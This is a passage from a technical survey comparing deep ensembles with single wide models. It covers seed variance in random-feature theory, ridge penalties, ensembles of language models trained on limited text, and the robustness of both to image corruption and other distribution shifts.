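| Four of width 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| One of width 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Splitting 800 features among four models leaves 75% more seed variance than putting them all in one model. With 4,000 features, the excess is about 8%. The gap is much larger closer to the interpolation threshold, where four models of width 110 leave a width term of 2.5, compared with 0.29 for one model of width 440.

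The ensemble has the same width term as a single model of width

$$n+K(D-n)=KD-(K-1)n .$$

Splitting the features is therefore equivalent to losing (K−1)n of them, or 300 in this example. One can think of each model as needing n features to fit the labels, with only the surplus reducing the variance. Four separate models together need 4n features to fit the labels, compared with n for one wide model. The loss is 300 features whether the total is 800 or 4,000, so it matters much less for the larger models.

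The table also shows why an ensemble should fall on the single-model line. Both errors are a constant plus a multiple of the width term, and averaging changes only that term. The ensemble of four models of width 200 has the same ID and OOD errors as one model of width 500. An ensemble thus has no effective robustness relative to that line, as Abe and colleagues found for image classifiers. The derivation applies to ensembles and single models trained on the same amount of data, without a penalty and above the threshold.

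### What disagreement between members measures

People often read disagreement between ensemble members as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. In these models it measures something narrower. Since the members' average prediction is $f_\infty(x)$, at least for Gaussian features, their variance at x is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f_\infty(x))^2\big],$$

the expected squared change in the prediction if one made the model infinitely wide. The correct label does not appear in this expression. A large variance means that a wider model would probably predict something else, and a small one means that widening would change little, whether or not the present prediction is any good.

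In the ReLU example with models of width 1,000, the shift multiplies the members' variance by 1.66, from 0.030 to 0.051, while a single model's error rises 3.5-fold. Judging the damage by the members' disagreement would therefore greatly underestimate it. With unlimited width, the members agree perfectly, but the OOD error is still 0.38. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a related collapse in deep learning models, whose estimates of epistemic uncertainty (the uncertainty due to limited knowledge) shrink as the models grow. Kirsch suggests that a large model may already act as an ensemble internally.

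With Gaussian features, s²(x) equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the training data. The disagreement is then a Bayesian uncertainty multiplied by a constant, so it can be meaningfully compared between inputs. Dern and colleagues show that this does not hold for other features. In one constructed example, two inputs have the same posterior variance, but the members' variance at one is 16/9 times that at the other. In simulations with 200 ReLU features and six training points, the two quantities also had visibly different shapes across the input range.

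### When the members are narrower than the training set

The argument above requires each member to fit every label. A ridgeless model with D < n generally cannot, so its fitted values replace the labels in the first sum. Averaging over seeds then has a different effect, similar to that of a ridge penalty.

Jacot and colleagues calculated the size of that effect for Gaussian features. Let $d_1,\dots,d_n$ be the eigenvalues of the infinitely wide model's kernel matrix on the training inputs, and let λ be the ridge penalty used in training each member. The average of many members is close to an infinitely wide model with a larger penalty $\tilde\lambda$, which solves

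$$D\,(1-\lambda/\tilde\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{d_i+\tilde\lambda}.$$

Suppose that λ is zero, n = 100, D = 50 and all the eigenvalues equal 1. The equation reduces to $100/(1+\tilde\lambda)=50$, so $\tilde\lambda=1$, and the average model reproduces half of each training label. This is because 50 random features span a random 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional space of possible label vectors, and projecting the label vector onto that subspace halves each label on average. With 25 features, the average model reproduces a quarter of each label.

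Jacot and colleagues checked the formula on 100 MNIST images of sevens and nines. The test error of the averaged models matched that of kernel regression with the predicted penalty almost perfectly. Their proof needs a positive λ because the constant in their error bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero. For ridgeless models with D < n, they therefore rely on simulations. Dern and colleagues prove that in this case the infinite ensemble is equivalent to ridge regression with an altered kernel.

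Below the threshold, adding members to the ensemble removes seed variance but leaves the extra shrinkage in place, while adding features to each member weakens the shrinkage. Which is better depends on the noise. According to Tripuraneni and colleagues' result on the best penalty, a ridgeless model of unlimited width shrinks its weights too little when ω is below σ², and an ensemble of narrow members can then beat it. Giving the wide model an explicit penalty could provide the same benefit.

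Above the threshold, a small explicit penalty has little effect on the equivalence. Jacot and colleagues prove that the effective penalty $\tilde\lambda$ is at most λD/(D−n) there. The average of many members therefore behaves as if the penalty were at most twice its actual size when D = 2n, and at most about 11% larger when D = 10n.

### The best penalty and the wrong penalty

Ruben and colleagues compare ensembles and single models at all widths, above and below the threshold. They fix the total number of features, KD, divide them equally among K models and choose the ridge penalty that gives each arrangement its lowest ID error. They prove that this lowest error rises with K, so one large model is never worse than an ensemble. In the proof, they take an ensemble with any penalty and choose a penalty for the larger model that leaves the bias unchanged. At that penalty, the larger model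 has lower variance than the ensemble.

The theorem assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that replacing the random features with Gaussian ones does not change the error. Other researchers have proved the error formula without this assumption for single models, but not yet for ensembles. Ruben and colleagues tested the result with ReLU features on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Splitting 1,024 features among more models always raised the lowest achievable error. When training examples were scarce, the increase became noticeable only once each model had about as many features as there were examples, or fewer.

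Splitting features among several models raises the error more when training data is plentiful. Ruben and colleagues derive how the error falls as the total number of features grows while each member has far fewer features than there are training examples. For their two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the error falls as $(KD)^{-s}$, where K is the number of members, D is the width of each, and s depends on how the growth is divided between K and D. The fitted exponents imply that a 16-fold increase in total features reduces the error by about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST if it all goes into width, but by only 13% and 43% if the number of members and their width each grow fourfold. Adding members of a fixed width eventually stops helping because it doesn't reduce the bias.

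A poorly chosen penalty can reverse the ranking. In the ReLU example with 100 training examples, no penalty and a budget of 110 features, one model of width 110 is just above the interpolation threshold. Its ID error is 2.8, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A single model of width 55 has an error of 0.79, so an ensemble of two such models cannot do worse. After the variances are swapped, the error is 4.9 for the wide model and 1.6 for the narrow one. The ensemble does better because putting all the features in one model places that model on the error peak, and a suitable ridge penalty would remove the peak.

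In an experiment with 8,192 training examples, Ruben and colleagues found that ensembles stayed near their lowest error over a wider range of penalties than single models did. They suggest that an ensemble may be the safer choice when fine-tuning the penalty is not possible.

The theorem concerns ID error at the penalty that is best for ID data. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that OOD error sometimes rose with width under such a penalty. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that one large model is also better than an ensemble on shifted data when both use penalties tuned before the shift. The pointwise ranking for ridgeless Gaussian models holds under every shift, but only when each ensemble member has more features than training examples.

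### Errors that neither method removes

Ensembling and widening can bring a finite model closer to $f_\infty$, but they can't reduce the error of $f_\infty$ itself. In the table, that error accounts for 0.38 of the ensemble's OOD error of 0.39 at D = 1,000, so adding members or features would barely help. If the infinitely wide model relies on a feature that predicts the label only in the training data, so does every large ensemble of these models. Reducing the error of $f_\infty$ takes different data, a different penalty or a different kind of feature.

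The equivalence also assumes that all members learn from the same examples and draw their features from the same distribution. Ruben and colleagues note that their theory excludes ensembles whose members specialise, such as mixtures of experts, in which different sub-networks handle different parts of a task. The proof does not cover members trained on different data, because they need not share one limiting prediction.

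The equivalence between an ensemble and one wide model does not cover learned features. Random-feature models of every width draw their first-layer weights from one fixed distribution, so they all have the same limit. If those weights are trained, narrow and wide networks can learn to respond to different properties of the input, and the average of the narrow networks may then have a different bias from the wide one. Ruben and colleagues conclude that if an ensemble of deep networks beats a single network of the same total size, with both well tuned, feature learning must be the reason. Experiments are needed to determine whether the equivalence holds for trained networks.

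## Trained networks: one large model or several small ones

In experiments on networks that learn their own features, one wide network usually does better than an average of narrower ones when every training example is new, but averaging often does better when the networks pass many times over a limited training set. With such repeated data, averaging some small language models gives a lower loss than even the loss projected for a single model of unlimited size. Most of these experiments used only ID data, so they can help show whether width and averaging remove the same error, but not how either performs after a shift.

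### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, fixed the total number of parameters and either put them all in one wide network or divided them among 2, 4, 8 or more thinner ones. They trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG-16 and a 28-layer WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also trained Transformers to translate German into English. They tested all the models only on in-distribution data.

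These networks usually have 15.3 million parameters for VGG-16, 36.8 million for the WideResNet and 39.5 million for the Transformer. Splitting each of these parameter budgets among several smaller networks improved the results. On CIFAR-100, sixteen WideResNets, each a quarter of the usual width, reached 82.52% accuracy, compared with 80.60% for one network of the usual width. Splitting also helped at larger budgets and often at budgets several times smaller. A single network was best only at the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, the best number of networks and the best size for each both increased.

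Some of this advantage could come from poor tuning of the large networks. When Chirkova and colleagues switched off regularisation, the best split for the image classifiers used more, smaller networks. But the advantage remained under two different tuning methods, and the ensemble members used settings chosen for single networks, which, if anything, favoured the single network.

The result looks like a contradiction of the random-feature theory, in which one wide model uses a given number of features better than several narrow ones. However, the parameter count of a deep network grows roughly as the square of its width. Sixteen networks of a quarter of the width therefore have four times as many units in total as the wide one. Suppose that a network of width D has D² parameters and a seed variance of v/D, and that its limited width adds a further error of a/D², which averaging cannot remove.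 The a/D² is an assumption made for illustration. With K networks and a budget of B = KD² parameters, these two parts of the error add up to

$$\frac{a}{D^2}+\frac{v}{KD}=\frac{a}{D^2}+\frac{vD}{B}.$$

The sum is smallest when D³ = 2aB/v. The best width and the best number of networks both grow as the cube root of the budget, and below a certain budget a single network is best. Chirkova and colleagues found this pattern. Several small networks can therefore outperform one large network with the same total number of parameters, even if width and averaging remove the same variance. Ruben and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because in their models the number of trained weights grows only in proportion to the width.

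### Narrow networks trained on fresh data

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas and colleagues compared widths mainly on data that the networks did not see twice. They trained ResNet-18s on five million CIFAR-like images and on ImageNet, applying heavy random augmentation each time they reused an ImageNet image. They also trained Transformers to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text. On fresh data, the training loss is also an ID test loss because the network has not yet learned from those examples. Vyas and colleagues did not test the networks on shifted data.

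One study divided the gap between a narrow network and an infinitely wide one into two parts. The variance is the improvement from averaging the outputs of networks trained from many seeds, and the "bias of narrower width" is the gap that remains after averaging. For narrow networks the bias was much larger than the variance, so a single wide network beat a large ensemble of narrower ones. Harder tasks had larger bias gaps. Neither widening nor averaging helped much beyond about 128 channels per layer for the CIFAR-like images, about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 units for the Wikipedia text.

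Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the speed of learning. They analysed small networks whose kernel hardly changes during training, and which learn some patterns in the data quickly and others slowly. Narrowing a network barely changed these speeds but put more of the target function into the patterns learned slowly. Narrower networks therefore learn the target more slowly whatever their seed, so averaging networks trained from different seeds does not remove the delay. The final kernels of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-like images differed with width in a similar way.

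The ranking was less consistent on repeated data. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 50,000 images with half of the labels wrong, variance was much larger, and some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. With 200,000 correctly labelled images, the test results still converged as the networks widened. The benefit of averaging therefore seems to depend on how heavily training has to reuse a limited data set. Chirkova and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200 passes, which may be why they saw a benefit from averaging that Vyas and colleagues did not see on fresh data.

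### Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text for training. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the log loss per token on held-out text from the same source, which is in-distribution (ID) data.

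With the usual training settings, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss rise, and the best model reached about 3.75. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights similar to the ridge penalty. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With the penalty, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as the number of parameters N grew. With N in billions, the fitted curve was

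$$\text{loss}=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} .$$

The loss of single models therefore approaches 3.43 as they get larger. For ensembles, Kim and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters that differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training data. The gap between the loss of a K-model ensemble and its limit shrank approximately as 1/K, and the fitted limit was 3.34. An ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43.

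The best settings for members of a large ensemble differed from those for a single model. Doubling the number of passes over the training data and halving the weight decay made each model overfit more, raising its loss from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. In the table, the entries for 300 million parameters and the last-column entries for 1.2 and 2.4 billion are measurements. The others are calculated from the fitted limits, assuming that the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrinks exactly as 1/K.

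| Total parameters | One model | 300M members, settings for one model | 300M members, settings for an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 600 million | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.37 |
| 2.4 billion | 3.45 | 3.37 | 3.32 |
| Unlimited | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.27 |

The reason worse members can make a better ensemble follows from an identity like Krogh and Vedelsby's. These ensembles average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and then rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one. If $f_k(c)$ is the probability that member k gives to token c, and y is the correct token, then

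$$-\log f_{\text{ens}}(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[-\log f_k(y)\big]-\log\frac1Z,\qquad Z=\sum_c\prod_{k=1}^{K}f_k(c)^{1/K}.$$

Whichever token is correct, Z equals 1 when all the members agree and is smaller when they disagree, so the last term is the gain from disagreement. An unlimited ensemble gains 3.57 − 3.34 = 0.23 with the settings for a single model and 3.71 − 3.27 = 0.44 with the settings for an ensemble. This increase of 0.21 more than offsets the members' extra loss of 0.14.

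Kim and colleagues also let both the number of members and the size of each grow without limit, and estimated a final loss of 3.17. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the equivalence found in random-feature models. If very large models with different seeds made the same predictions, a single model with the ensemble's settings could also reach 3.17, which contradicts the limit of 3.43 for well-tuned single models. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a limit above 3.43, so averaging did not make up for the small size of their members, much as Vyas and colleagues found for narrow networks.

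The limits are uncertain because Kim and colleagues fitted three constants to only four model sizes. However, repeating the fit for single models with three seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, much less than the gap of 0.09 between 3.43 and 3.34. The models also differed in depth, with 24 layers at 600 million parameters and 16 at 1.4 billion, so 3.43 is not strictly the limit of widening alone. The fitted limits at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens implied that the combined recipe needs less than half as much data as well-tuned single models to reach the same loss.

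The results carried over to three sets of multiple-choice questions: PIQA, on everyday physics, and SciQ and ARC Easy, on science. Kim and colleagues ran these tests only after choosing their methods by validation loss. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each averaged 64.4% correct. The best single model with tuned weight decay averaged 60.7%, and the best without it scored about nine points below the ensemble. Five models of 300 million parameters reached 63.0%, compared with 60.7% for one model of 1.4 billion, which is nearly the same total size. But two models of 300 million scored 60.4% and one of 600 million scored 60.0%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Five models of 150 million scored only 59.4%.

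These questions differ from ordinary web text, so the ensembles' results on them are some evidence that the gain survives a change of data. But accuracy mostly followed validation loss, as one would expect if the ensembles were simply better models. No experiment tested whether the ensembles lose less performance under a controlled shift than a single model with the same in-distribution loss.

Another experiment continued training Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One such model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. The ensemble did better even though all eight models started from the same pretrained weights, which often makes members too similar for averaging to help much. It also beat a model trained on 73 billion tokens, which scored 39.2%. Some of that saving in data came from better training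 settings, though. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data had already improved the single model trained on 4 billion tokens, while the larger run kept the original settings.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* found that most ensembles did worse than one larger model at a fixed budget. The ensemble advantage that Kim and colleagues found applies when data are scarce, computing power is plentiful and each member is already large for its training set.

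### Networks that each learn some of the features

One explanation for the ensembles' lower limit is that in each training run, the network learns only some of the features that could identify the correct answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, call data with several such features "multi-view". For example, a photograph of a car may show headlights, wheels and windows, any of which is enough to recognise it, but the wheels may not be visible if the car is photographed from the front.

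Their small example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. Each image may also contain a faint trace of a feature from the wrong class. A network that learns one feature per class recognises every image with both features and half of the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. It can still fit every training image by memorising the noise in the ones it cannot recognise.

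The seed determines which feature the network learns. If each feature is equally likely, the chance that none of K networks has learned the one needed for a particular one-feature image is $2^{-K}$. The average is correct if at least one member has learned that feature and K is small enough for that member's output to outweigh the faint traces. The expected error is then about $0.2\times2^{-K}$, or 10% for one network and 0.6% for five.

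A network could in principle learn both features, but the training signal becomes too weak before it does. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a unit with a weak response z to a feature strengthens that response at a rate proportional to z³, because the activation function is a smoothed ReLU that is proportional to z⁴ for small z. Under this rule alone, $1/z^2$ falls at a constant rate, so if the responses to two features start at 0.11 and 0.10, the weaker one has only reached 0.23 when the stronger one reaches 1. By then the network correctly classifies images that contain both features, so those images contribute almost nothing further to training. Only images that lack the stronger feature still strengthen the response to the weaker one, and there are too few of them for the network to learn it.

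The formal version has C classes and divides each input into patches. A patch containing feature v has the form

$$x_j=z_j\,v+\sum_{v'}\alpha_{j,v'}\,v'+\xi_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of the main feature, the α's are faint traces of all the features and $\xi_j$ is random noise. In a multi-view input, the strengths of each correct feature add up to at least 1 over its patches, and those of a wrong feature to at most 0.4. In a fraction μ of the inputs, one of the two correct features is much weaker. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a two-layer network trained on such data fits every training example but has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. An ensemble whose size grows only slowly with C has an error of at most 0.001μ.

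The proof shows that a single network's error stays near μ/2 for widths from slightly more than a constant up to C units per class. So widening does not remove the seed variance here, although averaging does. However, the theorem requires a very large number of classes. In the main text, the weaker feature's strength is about $C^{-0.01}$, which falls below 0.1 only when C exceeds $10^{100}$. The theorem shows that this kind of failure is possible, but gives little indication of how large it is in ordinary networks.

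Experiments on CIFAR-100 fit the account better than one might expect from the theorem's numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of a fixed network. Removing seven eighths of that layer's channels lowered single networks' accuracy from 79.1% to 76.9%, but an ensemble's only from 82.6% to 82.2%. Much of the layer's information is therefore redundant, and different networks seem to use different parts of it. Ensembles generally did not improve accuracy on artificial data drawn from normal distributions, which have no such structure. All of these tests used ID data.

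Distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce another model's outputs, is stronger evidence that the limit comes from training rather than size. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, below the limit of 3.43 that models trained in the ordinary way approach as they grow. A network of that size can evidently represent most of what the ensemble has learned. Distilling from a single model also helped, giving a loss of 3.44 compared with the teacher's 3.71.

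Allen-Zhu and Li argue that reducing variance is not the main reason ensembles work, because networks with different seeds have almost the same test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.2 to 0.4 points, while averaging ten networks added 3 to 5 points. But networks with similar accuracy can make different predictions. In *Agree to Disagree*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained 100 copies of each of ten image classifiers on each of three data sets. The copies they compared had nearly the same distribution of predicted probabilities over the in-distribution test set, yet disagreed considerably about individual images. Such disagreement is variance in the sense of the bias-variance decomposition, so the multi-view account is a theory of where seed variance comes from. Unlike the random-feature theory, it predicts that this variance can persist in wide networks.

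Whether an ensemble has effective robustness under a shift depends on how single networks improve. Suppose the share of one-feature images rises from 20% to 60%. In the small example, the error then triples, from 10% to 30% for one network and from 0.6% to 1.9% for an ensemble of five. If single networks improve by learning more features, the errors of better networks should also triple, and the ensemble has no effective robustness relative to them. But if they improve only on images for which they already have the right feature, the ensemble will do better after the shift than its ID error predicts.

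### Whether a wide network already contains an ensemble

Kirsch proposes nearly the opposite, that a wide network is an implicit ensemble. Each layer sums the contributions of many units, and this may average over different partial solutions much as an ensemble averages over networks. If so, as networks get wider, those trained from different seeds should agree more closely, and averaging several of them should help less.

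To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, with widths from 1 to 128 times a base width. Kirsch measured disagreement as the entropy, or uncertainty, of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, a difference that is zero when all members agree. On ordinary MNIST images, disagreement fell from 0.040 for the narrowest networks to 0.010 for the widest, while accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures unlike the training data, it fell from 0.228 to 0.110. Clothes have no correct digit label, so the experiment did not measure prediction loss after a shift.

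The decline stopped at the largest widths. On Fashion-MNIST the disagreement was 0.110 at both 32 and 128 times the base width, whereas seed variance proportional to 1/D would have shrunk by a factor of four. Disagreement is not exactly a variance, but the plateau suggests that some differences between seeds do not disappear with width, at least within the range tested.

Kirsch also recovered ten networks from a single wide one by learning which units to keep in each. They disagreed by 0.015 on MNIST, compared with 0.010 for ten separately trained networks as wide as the original. This is limited evidence of implicit ensembling, because the method searched for sub-networks that differed from each other. A wide network can also contain many workable sub-networks without averaging their predictions. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it.

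Allen-Zhu and Li tested a closely related idea by training the sum of ten narrow networks as one model. On CIFAR-100, this model reached an accuracy of only 73.2%, compared with 76.4% for a single network (a 28-layer ResNet of twice the basic width) and 81.1% for an ensemble of ten trained separately. So the model did not match the ensemble even though it contained ten such networks. Kim and colleagues found something similar for language models, where training ten jointly lowered the loss by only 0.02 relative to a single model.

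The result reverses when the features are fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained linear models on features from randomly initialised networks. On CIFAR-10, the best of ten such models reached 69.2% accuracy, their ensemble 73.3% and the jointly trained model 74.7%. This agrees with the random-feature theory. The contrast is good evidence that learning features breaks the equivalence, although joint training is only one way to build a large network.

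There was also no sign that language models trained from different seeds became more similar as they got larger. In the multiple-choice tests by Kim and colleagues, averaging five models raised accuracy over a single model by 3.2 points when each had 150 million parameters and by 5.5 points when each had 1.4 billion. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is uncertain that the gain from averaging grew with model size, but implicit ensembling predicts that it should shrink. Wider networks did agree more on MNIST, but they had plenty of data for an easy task, whereas all but the smallest of these language models had more parameters than the 200 million tokens in their training set.

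### Why forcing members to disagree can do harm

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement among members during training can help ensembles of small networks but tends to harm ensembles of large ones. Discouraging disagreement was often harmless for large networks.

The reason becomes clearer from a training objective of the form

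$$\text{average member loss}-\gamma\times\text{disagreement},$$

where γ sets the size of the reward. For the Brier score, Krogh and Vedelsby's identity makes this equal to the ensemble's own loss when γ = 1, so joint training is one case of it. A large network can give nearly every training image a probability close to 1 for the correct class. If two members both do so, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less accurate. Moving one of them from 1 to 0.6 lowers the average to 0.8, and with two classes the ensemble's Brier score rises from 0 to 0.08. In ordinary regression, one member can be too high and another too low, so that their errors cancel. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and errors near that limit all point the same way.

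Small networks still make many mistakes on the training data, so rewarding disagreement can lead them to make different mistakes. Large networks make few training mistakes, so the reward mostly disturbs correct predictions. The useful disagreement between large networks appears on new inputs. The overfitted language models of Kim and colleagues gained more from averaging without any such reward, because each could fit the same text in its own way.

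## Image corruption and rotation of growing strength

Experimenters can blur an image or add noise in measured steps without changing its correct label, which lets them test ensembles and wide networks as the shift grows. In these tests, an ensemble's advantage over a single network increases, but the ensemble's own loss increases by more. Most of the added error appears to be bias, which averaging over seeds cannot remove.

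In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths. They compared single networks with ensembles of ten and with several approximate Bayesian methods. Accuracy fell as the corruption grew stronger, and the ensembles were the most accurate under shift. The table gives the quartiles of the log loss over the corrupted test sets, so the upper quartile represents severe corruption. The paper's labels for CIFAR-10 evidently swap the lower and upper quartiles, and the table corrects them.

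| Corrupted test sets | One network | Ten networks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.578 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 1.120 | 0.653 | 0.467 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 2.356 | 1.543 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 1.859 | 1.621 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet, median | 2.912 | 2.446 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 4.305 | 3.661 | 0.644 |

From the lower to the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, the reduction grows by 0.58 while the ensemble's own loss grows by 1.20. On ImageNet, the reduction grows by 0.41 and the loss by 2.04. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, a single network does slightly worse than a model that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which would have a log loss of 2.30.

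Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from less extreme probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a single network's class scores by one number chosen on ordinary held-out data. This never changes which class ranks first, yet it lowered the upper-quartile loss on CIFAR-10 from 2.356 to 1.685, about four fifths of the ensemble's reduction. On ImageNet it achieved less than a fifth of the ensemble's reduction, so less extreme probabilities explain little of the advantage there.

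To check whether the ensemble's advantage came only from its size, they doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks. At medium and high strengths of corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate than the originals. I think this is weak evidence against width, because doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the parameters, while the ensemble has ten times as many as a single network. The wide networks were also not chosen to match the ensemble on ordinary images, as they were in Abe and colleagues' comparison. Still, the result suggests that a modest increase in width can do little against strong corruption.

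### How much of the added error is variance

One can measure bias and variance directly on corrupted images. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, did this by splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves of 25,000 images and training one ResNet-34 on each. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two networks' errors on a test image, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the vector with a one for the correct class. Half the squared distance between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Subtracting it from the average loss leaves the squared bias:

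$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert h_1\rVert^2+\lVert h_2\rVert^2\big)-\tfrac12\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2=h_1\cdot h_2 .$$

The estimated bias is therefore the inner product of the two networks' errors. If the networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.26, of which 0.16 is variance and 0.10 is bias. The estimate from a single image is noisy, but the average over a test set is stable. When Yang and colleagues repeated the estimate on two separate parts of the data, the results differed by about 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance.

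On ordinary images, bias fell as the networks widened, while variance first rose and then fell. Neal and colleagues had reported only the fall in variance. Both bias and variance were higher on CIFAR-10-C than on ordinary images, and most of the increase in loss came from bias. The two networks differ in their training images as well as their seeds, so the variance here includes $v_{\text{data}}$, which a deep ensemble cannot remove.

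Yang and colleagues plot these results for CIFAR-10-C as a whole, but the Brier scores of Ovadia and colleagues allow a rough estimate for each corruption severity. Averaging ten networks removes nine tenths of the seed variance, so the full seed variance is the ensemble's gain divided by 0.9. This estimate assumes that each quartile comes from the same corrupted images for both methods.

| Corrupted test sets | One network | Ten networks | Unlimited networks (estimate) | Seed variance as share of one network's loss |
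|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.285 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.553 | 26% |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 10% |
| ImageNet, median | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.660 | 10% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.826 | 10% |

From the lower to the upper quartile, seed variance accounts for about a fifth of the added loss on CIFAR-10 and a tenth on ImageNet. Even an unlimited ensemble would do worse on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images than a single network does at the median. Depth may help more here. Yang and colleagues found that deeper ResNets had lower bias and higher variance on both ordinary and corrupted images, and lower error on the corrupted ones.

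How quickly an ensemble approaches its limit is easier to predict. In *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2022) tested ensembles of up to seven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on three milder shifts: CIFAR-10.1, a further re-collection called CIFAR-10.2, and the ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10. As they added members, the losses on ordinary and shifted images moved together along a straight line and levelled off. The ensemble formula predicts this for squared error. If the ID loss is $F+v/K$ and the OOD loss is $F_*+v_*/K$, where v and $v_*$ are the seed variances on the two kinds of data, then eliminating K gives

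$$L_{\text{OOD}}=F_*+\frac{v_*}{v}\,(L_{\text{ID}}-F).$$

By the same formula, going from one network to two gives half of the possible gain from averaging, and using five gives 80%. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most of the gain came from the first five members, although ensembles kept improving up to 50 members. Results on ordinary images can therefore show when further members are no longer worth training, but estimating the floor $F_*$ requires labelled examples of the shifted data.

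Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also trained networks on partly wrong labels. Giving each ensemble member its own random label errors worked only slightly better than giving all members the same errors. So near the interpolation threshold, most of the variance that ensembling could remove came from the random seed.

### Lucky and unlucky seeds

The spread in accuracy between seeds is a different quantity from seed variance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) reports that only 36.2% of 60,000 networks classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly, yet the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images was only about 0.03 percentage points. Jordan estimated this standard deviation by subtracting the variation that independent errors on a finite test set would produce.

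Accuracy varies more between training runs under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and found that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.071 on ImageNetV2. The standard deviation was 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which shows the same classes in artistic styles, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Some seeds evidently produce networks that are slightly better at classifying sketches in general.

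Ordinary validation data would hardly help to find those seeds, because accuracy on ordinary images explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on any of the shifted sets. Keeping the seed with the best validation accuracy, as Vieira and colleagues suggest, would therefore achieve little for these shifts. Averaging avoids depending on one seed, but this matters little when the spread between seeds is a quarter of a point. The larger gains from averaging come from differences between the networks' predictions on individual images.

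### Predictions that approach a constant

Those disagreements may disappear when inputs are very unlike the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that network outputs then tend to move towards the best constant prediction, the one that would minimise training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c,y_i),$$

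where ℓ is the loss function. For squared error, $c^*$ is the average training label. For log loss, it is the frequency of each class, so for CIFAR-10 it gives every class 10%.

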